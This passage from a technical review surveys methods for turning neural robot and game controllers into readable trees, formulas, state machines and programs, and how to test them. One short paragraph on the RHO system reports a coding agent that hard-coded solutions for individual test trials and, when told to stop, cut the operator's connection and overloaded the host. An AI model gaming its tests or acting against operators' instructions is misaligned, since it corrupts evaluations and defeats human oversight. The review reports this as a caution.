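| Simulated task | Inputs | Network's reward | Tree's reward | Tree as share of network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 500 | 488 | 98% |
| Swimming | 8 | 355 | 355 | 100% |
| Landing a spacecraft, continuous thrust | 8 | 262 | 236 | 90% |
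| Half-cheetah | 17 | 8,898 | 5,023 | 56% |
| Walking on two legs | 17 | 3,917 | 1,815 | 46% |

The half-cheetah tree earned more reward than both the tree and the network from 2018, with about a fifth of the nodes. The result looks much worse than the 2018 one because the newer teacher was much harder to copy. The two studies may have used different versions of the simulator, so the comparison is rough. The walking tree's reward varied far more between runs than the network's.

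An extracted tree can outperform the network it came from. In a version of the landing task with only a few thrust settings, Ringer and Tokic's tree scored 233, while the network scored 149. They suggest that the network had overfitted and that the simpler tree smoothed out its irregularities.

They then tried to shrink the trees by counting how often the running controller visited each node, removing the least-visited ones, and running the smaller tree again. They kept each change only if the reward stayed above a floor and had not dropped too far since the last step. For the landing task with continuous thrust, a tree with 32 endpoints kept 78% of the teacher's reward. A larger tree with 126 endpoints kept only 62%, but the scores varied so much between runs that the difference may be noise.

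Pruning the least-visited branches is risky for safety rules. A child may run out of a doorway in front of the corridor robot once in ten thousand deliveries, so the branch that handles this would be among the first pruned. The reward check protects that branch only if the test runs include such an event. An engineer should add staged emergencies to the tests or mark certain branches as permanent.

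Controllers with more inputs generally produce larger trees. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) fitted one tree to each of several cooperating agents, each with 50 inputs. The trees had about 1,800 tests at a depth of 15 and 4,200 at a depth of 20. At that size, people can only read summaries, such as the share of tests that concern the distance to the nearest target (18%). These summaries show which inputs the controller relies on, but not when it would take a particular action, such as turning left.

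### A four-legged robot as trees, curves and formulas

A walking robot is a harder test because it has many joints and falls if the joint commands are slightly wrong. In *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion*, Acero and Li (2024) used separate networks to make a simulated Unitree A1, a dog-sized four-legged robot, walk, trot, pace and bound. Training each network took 205 hours of simulated time, while distilling it took only ten minutes of simulated time.

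Plain DAgger gave unstable gaits, so the teacher instead handed control to the student gradually. At first the teacher chose every action, then every second one, and so on down to every eighth. This kept the robot on its feet long enough to collect useful data while the student was still bad at walking.

They compared three kinds of student:

- *Boosted trees* add up the outputs of many small trees. The program fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones.
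- *Boosted curves* (their name is explainable boosting machines) add up one curve per input, plus a map for some pairs of inputs.
- *Symbolic regression* searches for a formula. It starts with random expressions, then repeatedly changes and recombines the ones that fit best. Acero and Li allowed addition, subtraction, multiplication, squares, cubes, sines and the S-shaped function tanh.

The table gives R², which is 1 for a student that copies the network's commands perfectly and 0 for one that always outputs their average.

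| Student | R² across the four gaits | Result without the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.95 to 0.99 | Stable for the whole test in every gait |
| Boosted curves | 0.96 to 0.99 | Stable for the whole test in every gait |
| Formulas | 0.66 to 0.73 | Failed within a couple of gait cycles |

The boosted trees even earned over 10% more reward than the network when walking, mostly by keeping closer to the requested speed and direction.

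The formulas did surprisingly well when the teacher chose every second action, generally matching the other students. They failed when it chose fewer than one action in six for walking and trotting, or one in four for pacing and bounding. The teacher had been correcting the formulas' errors before they could build up, so the formulas would have seemed to work if tested only in shared control.

This is not strong evidence against formulas in general. The search was slow, so Acero and Li ran it for only 20 iterations, and a longer search might have found better formulas. But each controller already had up to 90 terms, so a more accurate formula might well have been even harder to read.

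### How readable is a boosted model?

Each tree in a boosted model is easy to read, but the command is the sum of all their outputs. If a joint's model had a hundred trees, a reader would have to follow a hundred paths and add the results, then do the same for the robot's other eleven joints. People therefore study such a model through summaries, such as plots of how the command changes as one input varies.

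Boosted curves are easier to inspect. One of Acero and Li's plots shows how the height of the front left foot affects the hip above it. Another shows that the last command to the opposite hind leg's thigh and the thigh's current position have almost no effect on this hip unless they have opposite signs. Engineers can also see how much each curve added to the command at any moment, which is useful after an accident.

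But when a model adds up its terms, the others can outweigh the one that should stop the robot. Suppose a boosted-curve model sets the corridor robot's speed at 0.6 m/s, minus 0.8 for a person nearby, plus 0.3 for an urgent parcel. With both present, the robot moves towards the person at 0.1 m/s. The curve for "person nearby" looks safe by itself, so the engineer finds the fault only by checking combinations of inputs. A tree that tests for a nearby person first, and stops the robot if there is one, avoids this fault.

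The summaries also depend partly on the student. Acero and Li found that the two boosted models ranked the inputs differently, although they imitated the same network almost equally well, so the rankings can't be read as facts about the network. In most cases the boosted trees ranked the robot's own previous commands highest. That makes sense for a rhythmic gait, but it does little to explain why the robot might fall.

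Sets of if-then rules have a similar problem when the matching rules choose the action by majority vote. In *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024) extracted such rules from networks that played Atari games, and the drop in score varied widely. For one Pong network with a shortened list of inputs, the score fell from 19.0 to 15.0. For another with the full list, it fell from 17.0 to −15.8, which is not far above random play. Each score is an average over only five games, but the gap is too large to be chance. Engineers will probably need to extract rules from several networks and keep the one that loses the least performance.

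### Better tests and formulas at the endpoints

An ordinary tree compares one input at a time with a threshold, which works badly when the decision depends on a relation between two inputs. Suppose the corridor robot receives its own position and the person's position on a map. "Stop if the person is less than 1.5 m ahead" is a single test on the difference between the two positions. A tree that can only test each position separately needs many tests to approximate this rule, with different thresholds for each short stretch of corridor.

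INTERPRETER (Kohler et al., 2024) therefore adds the difference between every pair of inputs to the features that CART can test. It first removes inputs that never change, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs. In the game Seaquest, this cut the inputs from 172 to 54. With the differences included, trees of 64 nodes matched or beat their teacher network in six of eight Atari games, while no tree without them came close to its teacher. The program read object positions from the game's memory, so it avoided the errors that a camera would add.

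INTERPRETER writes each tree as a short Python program, which an engineer can edit. In Seaquest, a submarine is supposed to rescue divers, but the game's reward favours shooting enemies. The original program brought back at least one diver in 18.6% of games. Kohler and colleagues added one line at the top that sends the submarine to the surface once it has a diver, and the figure rose to 98.5%.

The researchers also found a hidden fault in the Pong-playing program. One of its six tests used the opponent's vertical position instead of the ball's. The two are almost perfectly correlated in normal play, so the fault caused no trouble until the researchers made the opponent stand still after each shot. Replacing one variable name fixed the program without retraining.

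INTERPRETER's trees failed to control two simulated robots that must balance, a hopper and a two-legged walker. Kohler and colleagues report that the method matched its teacher on half-cheetah, but Ringer and Tokic, who based their extraction on the same method, got 56%. Results on this task evidently depend heavily on the teacher and on how the trees are fitted.

An engineer who knows some physics can give the tree a useful combination of inputs directly. Al-Tamari and Kadour gave their tree an input called pole urgency, the pole's angle plus a constant times its rate of turn. One test on this input replaces many separate tests on the angle and the rate, and a depth of only 7 was enough. For the corridor robot, the equivalent would be the distance to the person minus the current stopping distance.

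In their experiment, a tree with fixed outputs replaced a smooth controller. Each endpoint of the tree gives one force, so the tree switched rapidly between pushing the cart left and pushing it right. The pole never settled. The size of its swing is unclear because the paper reports about 0.5 radians, which contradicts its stated failure limit of 0.209 radians.

Putting a formula at each endpoint avoids the jumps. For the corridor robot, the tree might be:

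```
distance below 1.5 m?
  yes -> speed 0
  no  -> speed 0.4 × (distance - 1.5), up to 1.0
```

The speed now rises smoothly from zero as the person moves away. Bastani and colleagues tried such a tree on the cart and pole, with one test and a weighted sum of the inputs at each of its two endpoints, and it earned the maximum reward. The teacher was a conventional controller from control theory, which weighted sums can imitate well, so a neural teacher might need a larger tree.

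### The best possible small tree

A good copy of the teacher is not always the best small controller. The teacher's strategy may be too complicated for a tree with seven tests, while a different and simpler strategy would fit. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, search for this simpler strategy without a teacher. They write the whole problem as a mixed-integer linear program, a type of optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The variables include the test at each node, the action at each endpoint, and x(s,a), which measures how often the controller takes action a in situation s. A solver then looks for the tree that maximizes

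Σ x(s,a) · R(s,a)

where R(s,a) is the expected reward for that action. The constraints ensure that the frequencies match the way situations follow one another, and that the controller takes only the action its tree selects.

With at most seven tests, these trees performed nearly as well as the best possible controller of any size in 8 of 13 small problems. In one navigation task, a tree that exactly copied the best controller needed 68 tests, but the optimal small tree performed equally well with seven.

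The comparison with VIPER shows where imitation goes wrong. On a 12-by-12 grid with holes in the ice, VIPER's small tree scored 0.19 on a scale where random play gets 0 and perfect play gets 1, while the optimizer's tree scored 0.68. VIPER had used some of its few endpoints to copy the teacher's moves in a part of the grid that its own tree almost never reached. In another problem, the best action depended on two inputs together, and neither was informative alone. CART could not detect this pattern because it picks one test at a time, and VIPER scored 0.34 while the optimizer scored 1.

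The optimizer needs a complete list of situations and the probabilities of moving between them. The 13 problems had between 16 and 2,424 situations, and within two hours the solver proved its tree optimal for only seven of them. On the largest, a game of noughts and crosses, VIPER was clearly better. A camera-based controller has far too many situations to list. But if an engineer divides the corridor into cells, as for a shield, the robot's stopping behaviour might need only a few hundred.

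### Trees trained directly

Another option is to train the tree itself by reinforcement learning. Standard training needs outputs that change gradually as it adjusts the constants, and a hard test doesn't provide this. Silva and Gombolay's networks use soft switches for this reason, but getting a readable tree means turning these into hard tests afterwards. With the threshold at 1.5 m and α = 1, a soft switch still gives "stop" a weight of 0.38 when the person is 2 m away, while the hard version gives it zero. Training tuned the threshold for the soft behaviour, so the hard tree may perform much worse. When Vos and Verwer tried trees of this kind on their 13 problems, the results were no better than random.

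*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes SYMPOL, a method that keeps the tests hard whenever the tree chooses an action and treats them as gradual only when calculating how to adjust the constants. The tree therefore runs exactly as it was trained, with no loss from a final conversion. SYMPOL works with any reinforcement learning procedure that adjusts constants in this way, so it needs neither a teacher nor a complete model.

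Training a tree directly makes most sense when the engineer has decided from the start to use a tree as the controller. It can't help someone who needs to audit an existing network, because the new tree may behave quite differently from that network.

### Trees for single neurons

An engineer may want to keep a network and find out what its parts do. In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) fitted a small decision tree to each neuron in a network. Each tree predicts its neuron's output from quantities such as joint angles and speeds. A second model infers the most likely path through the tree from the neuron's output. While the robot runs, a monitor can use this second model to turn the neuron's activity into a description of the situation.

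In a network that controlled half-cheetah, one neuron's activity rose and fell with the phases of the gait. Another was most active when a foot touched down too early and the robot was about to trip or flip forwards. A monitor could track the second neuron and slow the robot before it fell. In the most readable type of network tested, the tree describing each neuron was short, with about four paths with two tests each.

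Unlike the extraction methods of the early 1990s, this method doesn't assume in advance what a neuron represents. But it can describe a neuron only in terms people chose beforehand. If a neuron in the corridor robot responded to shiny floors and nobody had listed shininess as a quantity, the tree would describe the neuron using listed quantities that correlated with its response. Wang and colleagues also used deliberately small networks. Each tree covers a single moment, so it can't express a condition like "tripped twice in the last second".

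### Choosing a form

In Kohler and colleagues' 2025 comparison, no form of controller was best on every task. Trees tended to do best on Atari games, and small networks on simple control tasks. The number of inputs was the strongest predictor of how compact a good controller could be. Fairly compact programs solved Pong, which has 20 inputs, and half-cheetah, which has 17, but nothing they tried solved Seaquest, which has 180. Reducing the number of inputs therefore often helps more than using a cleverer extraction method.

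The table suggests where to start. Its boundaries are rough, because nearly all the evidence comes from simulated benchmarks.

| Controller | Purpose | Form to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 8 inputs, a few discrete actions | Read all of it, edit it or prove something about it | A small tree from VIPER, or an optimal one if a complete model has at most a few hundred situations |
| Up to about 8 inputs, continuous commands | The same, with smooth motion | A small tree with a formula at each endpoint |
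| About 20 named inputs, discrete actions | Find and correct faults | A tree program with tests on differences |
| Dozens of inputs, several motors | Replace the network, or study how each input affects the commands | Boosted curves |
| More than about 50 inputs | Audit the whole controller | None of these until someone has shortened the list of inputs |
| A small network that will stay in use | Warn of trouble while it runs | Trees for single neurons |
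| No network yet | Run a readable controller from the start | A tree trained directly |

The corridor robot could fit the second or fifth row. If its network takes several hundred laser readings, an extracted tree would probably be huge. If a separate program first reduces the scan to the distance and speed of the nearest person, the controller has only those two inputs and the robot's own speed, and a tree with a few tests may be enough.

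## Extracting state machines and programs

A decision tree chooses each action from the current readings alone, so it can't keep track of which stage a task has reached. Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a peg and push it into a hole. When the gripper is above the hole, the arm should fetch the peg if it hasn't yet, insert the peg if it is holding it, and stop if the peg is already in. A touch sensor would show whether the arm is holding the peg. But the gripper is empty both before the arm fetches the peg and after it inserts it, and the camera may not show which is the case, because the gripper can hide the hole.

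A state machine can store the stage. In the corridor robot's machine, DRIVING and STOPPED each have one fixed speed, which makes it a Moore machine. In a Mealy machine the output depends on both the state and the latest input, so a few states can produce many different actions:

```
EMPTY     peg below  -> grasp,      then HOLDING
          hole below -> go to peg,  stay EMPTY
HOLDING   peg below  -> go to hole, stay HOLDING
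          hole below -> insert,     then DONE
DONE      either     -> stop,       stay DONE
```

### Learning a machine from questions

The L* algorithm, which Dana Angluin published in 1987, can reconstruct such a machine without looking inside the controller. It treats two histories as the same state if the controller would respond identically to anything that came next. Nobody can try every possible future, so L* starts with short tests and records the responses in a table:

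```
history so far     if peg below    if hole below
nothing yet        grasp           go to peg
peg                go to hole      insert
peg, hole          stop            stop
```

L* starts with the first row and extends the history by one input. The responses after "hole" are the same as at the start, so the machine is still in its first state. The responses after "peg" are new, so L* adds a second state, and "peg, hole" gives a third. Every further extension repeats a known row, so the table is closed and L* can construct the machine.

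L* then asks a teacher whether the machine is right. Suppose the arm needs two pushes to insert the peg. Both short tests give the same responses before and after the first push, so L* merges the two situations and predicts that the arm will push forever. The teacher gives a counterexample in which the arm stops after "peg, hole, hole". L* adds this history to the table and finds that two histories with identical rows lead to different rows after one more "hole". It therefore adds the longer test "hole, hole", which separates a half-inserted peg from one that the arm has not yet pushed.

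Robots rarely provide such a teacher. Camera images never repeat exactly, and recordings cannot show what the arm would have done in a situation that never occurred.

### ENAP: a state machine from recorded movements

*Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (Pan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adapts L* to work from recordings. The method, ENAP, first uses an encoder network to compress each camera image and the arm's position into a list of numbers. A clustering program then groups similar lists, and each group becomes an input symbol, with roughly the role of "hole below". Nobody has to label the groups or decide how many there should be.

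When the recordings come from a trained controller, ENAP reuses that controller's encoder, so the state machine describes structure in the network's internal features. When they come from a person steering the arm, ENAP starts from DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, and produces a new controller rather than explaining an existing one.

A second network compresses each history of symbols and actions into a vector. Training pulls successive vectors together while the symbol stays the same and pushes them apart when the symbol changes. Histories whose vectors point in nearly the same direction count as the same state.

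L* can now look up answers in the recordings. To find what follows a state, it collects every recorded moment with a similar history, along with the action taken and the next vector. If that vector is unlike all the known states, it becomes a new state. For the final check, the program traces test demonstrations through the machine and uses any that the machine can't follow as counterexamples. The machine has no transitions for events missing from the recordings, such as a dropped peg if nobody dropped one during the demonstrations.

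Each transition stores the average of the recorded actions, which is too coarse for inserting a peg. A small network therefore adds a correction:

command = average action for this transition + correction from the network

For example, the average might be 20 mm down and the correction 3 mm to the left. Training alternates between extracting the state machine and improving the encoder and correction network, because a better encoder can lead to different symbols.

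The table compares ENAP's success rates with those of other controllers. π0 is the predecessor of π0.5, and FLOWER is another vision-language-action model.

| Task | Comparison | ENAP |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated cube stacking, from demonstrations | π0: 73.4% | 76.0% |
| Simulated peg insertion, from demonstrations | π0: 51.6% | 63.2% |
| Simulated peg insertion, from a specialist controller | That controller: 86.7% | 85.6% |
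| CALVIN, five steps in a fixed order | FLOWER: 90.6% | 96.8% |
| CALVIN, five steps that depend on earlier ones | FLOWER: 15.9% | 28.2% |
| Physical arm, joining Lego bricks | π0.5: 58.8% | 88.2% |
| Physical arm, sorting cans | π0.5: 76.5% | 94.1% |
| Physical arm, moving a clothes hanger | π0.5: 64.7% | 94.1% |

ENAP's advantage over vision-language-action models reached 27% when data were scarce, which suggests that the state machine supplies structure the larger models need more examples to learn. On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark for long tasks, ENAP extracted its state machine from FLOWER and used 39% fewer parameters, 571 million instead of 947 million. Nearly all of the remaining parameters belong to the image and language encoder that ENAP keeps, so the readable state machine still depends on a large unreadable network. ENAP also failed in most runs of the harder CALVIN task.

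The physical tests used a Kinova Gen3 arm and about 25 demonstrations per task. The scores are consistent with 17 trials per task, which would make the hanger result 16 successes against 11. The gap is encouraging, but a few lucky runs could account for much of it.

### What the network still decides

The extracted machine helps show how a task is organized. For peg insertion, it includes a transition back to an earlier state after a failed attempt. In the Lego task, the arm keeps adjusting in the "align" state until the camera image matches the "insert" state. When the brick could start in any of six positions, the machine grouped them into three routes.

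The state machine shows which routes the arm can take, but not why it takes a particular one. In a version with two starting positions, two routes lead out of the grasping state. The correction network computes a movement from the image, and the next observation then fits only one of the routes. An engineer would have to study the network to find out what determines the route.

The network also controls the fine motion, and ENAP's formula doesn't limit the size of its correction. If the corridor robot had such a controller, its STOPPED state might store an average speed of 0 while the network added 0.3 m/s. The robot would then creep forward even though the diagram showed it as stopped. An engineer would need to cap the correction or put a safety filter after it.

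The state names also need checking, because a GPT model produced names such as "Hold" from representative images, and a name may not fit every situation in its group. Different encoders produced different machines for the same peg task, and Pan and colleagues report that a machine's structure is sensitive to the method's settings.

### Searching for a program

A program can combine conditions with arithmetic and past readings, which makes it more flexible than a tree with fixed outputs. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) used a method called neurally directed program search (NDPS) to extract programs from networks that drove a simulated racing car in the game TORCS.

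An engineer first writes a sketch, which lists the permitted building blocks. For the car, these were "if" conditions and PID controllers, standard controllers that steer a reading towards a target. A PID controller adds three terms, based on the current error, the sum of recent errors, and how fast the reading is changing. The sketch leaves the conditions and constants open.

The search then works like this:

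```
record the network driving a lap
find a starting program that imitates it well
repeat:
    let the program drive, and record the situations it reaches
    ask the network for its action in each of them
    list programs with a similar structure, shorter ones first
    tune the constants of each
    keep the program whose actions are closest to the network's
stop when the program's reward no longer improves
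```

To tune the constants, NDPS uses Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model of the results so far and uses it to choose the next values to try. The loop borrows DAgger's idea of letting the student drive. One program it found for the accelerator, rewritten here for readability, was:

```
if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line: target = 0.44
otherwise:                                     target = 0.40
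acceleration =  3.97 × (target - engine speed)
             +  0.01 × (sum of the last five errors)
             + 48.79 × (previous engine speed - current engine speed)
```

Position runs from −1 to 1 across the track, and the simulator scales engine speed to between 0 and 1. The program uses only two of the car's 29 sensors. Removing parts of the method showed which ones mattered:

| Controller | Lap time, easier track | Lap time, harder track |
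|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0:54 | 1:50 |
| NDPS program | 1:02 | 2:39 |
| NDPS without "if" conditions | 1:02 | 2:45 |
| Search without a network to imitate | 2:07 | None within 12 hours |
| NDPS without situations from the program's own driving | None within 12 hours | None within 12 hours |
| NDPS without a sketch | None within 12 hours | None within 12 hours |

The network was the fastest driver on both tracks, and the search relied on it to find a good program. The "if" conditions made almost no difference on the easier track. A condition that looks important in an extracted program may have little effect, and an engineer can check by deleting it and rerunning the program.

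The programs also finished all four tracks that were new to both them and the networks, while the networks crashed on every one. Verma and colleagues took this as evidence that programs transfer better to new situations. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suspected that the programs finished because they drove more slowly, so they halved the reward for speed and retrained the networks. Of the 13 networks that learned the easier training track, 76% could finish one of the two new tracks paired with it and 69% could finish the other. All four networks that learned the harder training track finished both of the new tracks paired with it.

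Caution therefore explains much of the difference, though probably not all of it. Only 13 of 30 training runs on the easier track and 4 of 15 on the harder one produced a network that could finish even the track it trained on. An engineer who wants a robot to cope with new buildings should still try a more cautious reward before assuming the robot needs a program.

### Closing the gap between network and program

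As with small trees, a program that closely imitates a network can still perform badly. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) introduced PROPEL, a method that keeps the program and the network close together. It adds a small neural correction to the current program, trains the correction by reinforcement learning, searches for a new program that imitates the combination, and repeats the cycle with that program. In three control tasks, including TORCS, this gave significantly better programs than earlier methods.

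Inala and colleagues applied a similar idea to state machines in 2020. Their example is a car leaving a tight parking space. It moves forward to the left until it is too close to the car in front, then backwards to the right, and repeats this until it can get out. A teacher searches for successful sequences of actions but gets a lower score for ones that a state machine can't reproduce. This steers the search towards the repeating pattern rather than movements specific to each parking space.

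LEAPS, a method that Trivedi and colleagues published in 2021, searches for a program that earns a high reward instead of imitating a controller. It first trains a network to represent programs as vectors, so that programs that behave similarly are close together, and then searches among those vectors. Rajabpour and colleagues compared LEAPS with small networks that received only limited observations and their own previous action. When five grid-world tasks were enlarged to 100 × 100 cells, the networks kept perfect scores on four and LEAPS on two.

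A trained network can also replace the slow search for a formula. Wang, Bulitko and colleagues (2026), in *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 450,100 random formulas and examples of their outputs. The transformer writes a formula to match the actions a controller took in 64 situations. This took 0.63 seconds on average, and the formulas were more accurate than those from a 45-minute genetic search.

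The controllers belonged to simulated creatures that eat grass on a grid, each with a network of only 300 weights. One formula reproduced 99% of a creature's choices. Under this formula, the creature moves left, up or right towards the most grass, unless its age, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds all three grass readings, in which case it moves down. The formula is easy to read, but it is unclear why age should send a creature down. The test situations were random, so the 99% may not hold in the situations a creature actually meets.

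### Controllers that language models write as code

Language models can write a robot controller as code and improve it by trial and error. This differs from extraction because, as with a tree trained directly, there is no existing controller to explain. In *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, Hu et al. (2026) report readable programs that performed about as well as the reinforcement learning method PPO on two standard control tasks.

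*RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) developed whole folders of code in this way. Each folder contains the robot's task logic, motion routines and recovery steps, along with code that calls trained networks for perception and grasping. A coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, changes the code, tries it in a simulator, reads the error messages and revises it. If the new version scores better than its parent on a small set of tasks, RHO tests it on a larger set. RHO keeps versions that are best on at least one task, even if they are weak overall, since a later edit may build on them.

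On seven simulated tasks from the Robosuite benchmark, RHO's final program succeeded in 490 of 700 trials (70.0%) without a language model writing or correcting code during the trials. The best earlier system reached 68.3% but made up to 66 language-model calls per trial. Success varied widely by task, and RHO's program wiped up a spill in all 100 trials but fitted a nut in only one. On LIBERO-PRO, which changes object positions or task descriptions, RHO scored 45.0%, compared with 12.8% for π0.5.

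Forcing the code into a more readable form seemed to reduce success:

| Form of the code | Language model | Success on Robosuite |
|---|---|---|
| Several files | GPT-5.5 | 70.0% |
| One file | GPT-5.5 | 63.9% |
| Free form | Qwen3.6-27B | 35.0% |
| State machine | Qwen3.6-27B | 18.1% |
| Behaviour tree (subtasks with fallbacks) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.9% |

The comparison between the two Qwen rows is the most informative because the model is the same. The behaviour-tree result is harder to interpret because that run used a different model and called the simulator only 28 times, compared with 1,776 for the best run. The lack of testing may have mattered more than the form of the code.

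Engineers can inspect and repair this code, but several files of perception checks and retries take much longer to read than a small tree. Engineers should also look for code that works only in the test. In early runs, an agent wrote fixed solutions for individual trials. When told to stop, it closed the operator's connection and overloaded the host computer. Elmaaroufi and colleagues responded by isolating the agent from the scoring program. All their results come from simulation. NVIDIA's *ENPIRE*, by contrast, has coding agents refine controllers through trials on physical robots.

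### Editing a machine to steer the network

Editing an extracted state machine doesn't automatically change the trained controller. *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* (Pan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReStruct, which connects the two. ReStruct extends ENAP so that a user can change the robot's behaviour by stating a preference in ordinary language, without retraining.

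Suppose an arm has learned to stack two cubes in either order, and the user asks it to pick up the red one first. A vision-language model checks whether the machine's symbols can express the request. If there is only one symbol for "pick", it splits the symbol into "pick red" and "pick blue". It then writes a temporal-logic formula:

```
F ( pick_red & X F pick_blue )
```

This means that the robot eventually picks up the red cube and later the blue one. The sequence blue, red, blue also satisfies this condition, so the condition matches the request only if the robot picks up each cube once.

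A program converts the formula into a second state machine and combines it with the task machine. Each state of the combined machine records the stage of the task and the progress towards satisfying the preference. ReStruct then replays recorded demonstrations through the combined machine. A demonstration of picking up blue and then red ends without satisfying the formula, so ReStruct discards it. ReStruct takes new lists of actions for the transitions from the demonstrations that pass, and deletes any transition that none of them use.

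Replay is needed because a logically valid plan may be physically impossible. An arm that learned to drop cans into a bin may grasp them from above. If the user asks it to put a can on a shelf, the plan "pick, then place on shelf" is valid, but a hand above the can won't fit under the next shelf up. Replay selects grasps from demonstrations that ended at the shelf. The trained controller then chooses among these actions, adds a correction and limits the result to the range of the recorded actions. This limit partly closes the gap in ENAP, though it is only as safe as the recordings.

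The researchers measured how often the robot completed the task and followed the preference. Each simulated result comes from 64 trials across eight random seeds, and each physical result from 32 trials. π0.5 received the preference in its prompt.

| Task with a preference | π0.5 | ReStruct |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated cube stacking, first preference | 37.5% | 98.4% |
| Simulated peg insertion | 50.0% | 95.3% |
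| Simulated pushing of a block to two targets, second preference | 6.2% | 34.4% |
| Physical arm, cans into bowls of new colours, first preference | 43.8% | 100% |
| Physical arm, carrying a teapot past a power strip | 18.8% | 100% |
| Physical arm, covering blocks with a cone, second preference | 9.4% | 78.1% |

Across all the preferences, ReStruct averaged 70.9% in simulation and 92.5% on the physical arm. Without replay, success on the cube-stacking task fell from 98.4% to 14.1%, so editing the symbols alone would rarely have worked. In the can-sorting demonstrations, each can always went into a bowl of its own colour. The robot could still put a can in a different bowl because the demonstrations included each part of the movement separately, but ReStruct cannot add a skill that nobody demonstrated.

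It also can't guarantee that the robot follows a rule. In the block-pushing test, the arm completed the task in 43.8% of trials but followed the preference in only 34.4%. Roughly a fifth of the successful runs broke the preference, even though the combined machine contained only plans that satisfied the formula. Pan and colleagues attribute such failures to the frozen network, which still tends towards its original behaviour. For a preference such as "red cube first", occasional failures may be acceptable. But if the user asked the corridor robot to keep farther away from people, an engineer would also have to change the distance in its safety filter.

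## Testing whether extracted rules match the controller and can be read

After extracting a decision tree from the corridor robot's network, an engineer can compare the tree's commands with the network's, let the tree drive the robot, measure how smoothly the robot moves, and ask people to work with the tree on paper. These tests measure different things, so a tree can pass one and fail another.

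### Agreement with the network

Fidelity is the share of test situations in which the rules and the network choose the same action. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, writes it as

fidelity = 1 − Prob(f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x))

where x is a test situation, f_R(x) is the rules' output and f_N(x) is the network's. The test situations should be ones that the tree-building program never saw. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, for example, the researchers fitted trees to 100,000 recorded situations and measured fidelity on another 20,000.

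Even at 99% fidelity, rules extracted from a controller that makes 50 decisions a second, or 3,000 a minute, disagree with the network about 30 times a minute. Where those disagreements occur matters more than how many there are. An isolated disagreement in an empty corridor lasts 0.02 s, and a robot moving at 1 m/s travels 2 cm in that time. If all 30 come in a row as the robot approaches a person, the robot keeps driving for 0.6 s after the network would have braked and travels 60 cm.

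High fidelity is also easy to achieve when one action dominates. If a person is near the corridor robot for 1% of its shift, the rule "always drive" can agree with the network 99% of the time even though it never stops for anyone. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) reports a network that chose the same action throughout its games of MsPacman, so a one-line rule would match it perfectly. Engineers should report agreement separately for each action, alongside the score of the best rule that always chooses the same action.

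When the command is a speed, the rules rarely match it exactly, so researchers often average the squared difference instead. This average also doesn't show where the errors occur. A tree that is off by 0.05 m/s at every step scores 0.0025, and so does a tree that is off by 1 m/s at one step in 400 and exact at the rest.

The result also depends on whether the network or the rules controlled the robot when the engineer collected the test situations. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* (Bewley, 2020) distinguishes fidelity in situations the network reaches, situations the rules reach when they control the robot, and situations someone picks because they matter. These scores can differ widely, because the rules' mistakes may take the robot to places where the network never goes.

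### When the rules drive

*Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* (Jia, 2026) describes a student network that passed every comparison with its teacher on recorded data but failed when it controlled a simulated robot arm. The teacher was Octo, a general-purpose robot network with 12 layers, and the student had eight. The student was a smaller network rather than a set of rules, but the same tests apply to extracted rules. On 600 recorded movements, the student's accuracy in predicting the gripper's state was 99.6% of the teacher's, and its error in the direction of movement matched the teacher's. When each network controlled the arm to put an aubergine in a basket, the teacher succeeded in 40 of 72 runs and the student in none.

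In 24 runs that Jia recorded in detail, the student moved the aubergine in 18 and grasped it in 11, but never got it to the basket. More training on recorded data didn't help. Replacing half of the training data with the teacher's own runs in the test environment raised the student's success to 18 of 36 runs, compared with 17 for the teacher. This is only one case, but the missing test took just two dozen runs to expose a fault that 600 recordings had not.

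Trees with higher fidelity can drive worse. In *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020) fitted trees to hand-written controllers for simulated traffic. The largest trees agreed with their target in more than 99.9% of unseen situations, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes, possibly because they changed acceleration less often. However, the trees failed only about one to four times in 100 runs, so chance could explain much of the difference.

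Extracted rules can also control a system well while disagreeing with the network. The student in Bastani and colleagues' row of squares, for example, turned the wrong way and still collected nearly the full reward. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a tree earned 23% more reward over 100 test episodes than the network it was extracted from. In one episode, the tree kept the grid running to the end but briefly loaded a power line to more than 1.2 times its limit. The total reward can obscure an overload like this, so engineers need to count violations of operating limits separately.

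Kohler and colleagues compared about 40,000 distilled controllers, of which some 35,000 were for classic control tasks such as balancing a pole, 5,000 for robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, such as half-cheetah, and 400 for Atari games. Students almost always matched their teachers on the classic tasks, but on the MuJoCo robots and Atari games they fell short on average, even with the best imitation method. Individual controllers can differ from the average, as Acero and Li's stable boosted trees for a four-legged robot show, so new controllers each need to be tested by running them on their task.

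### Searching for dangerous situations

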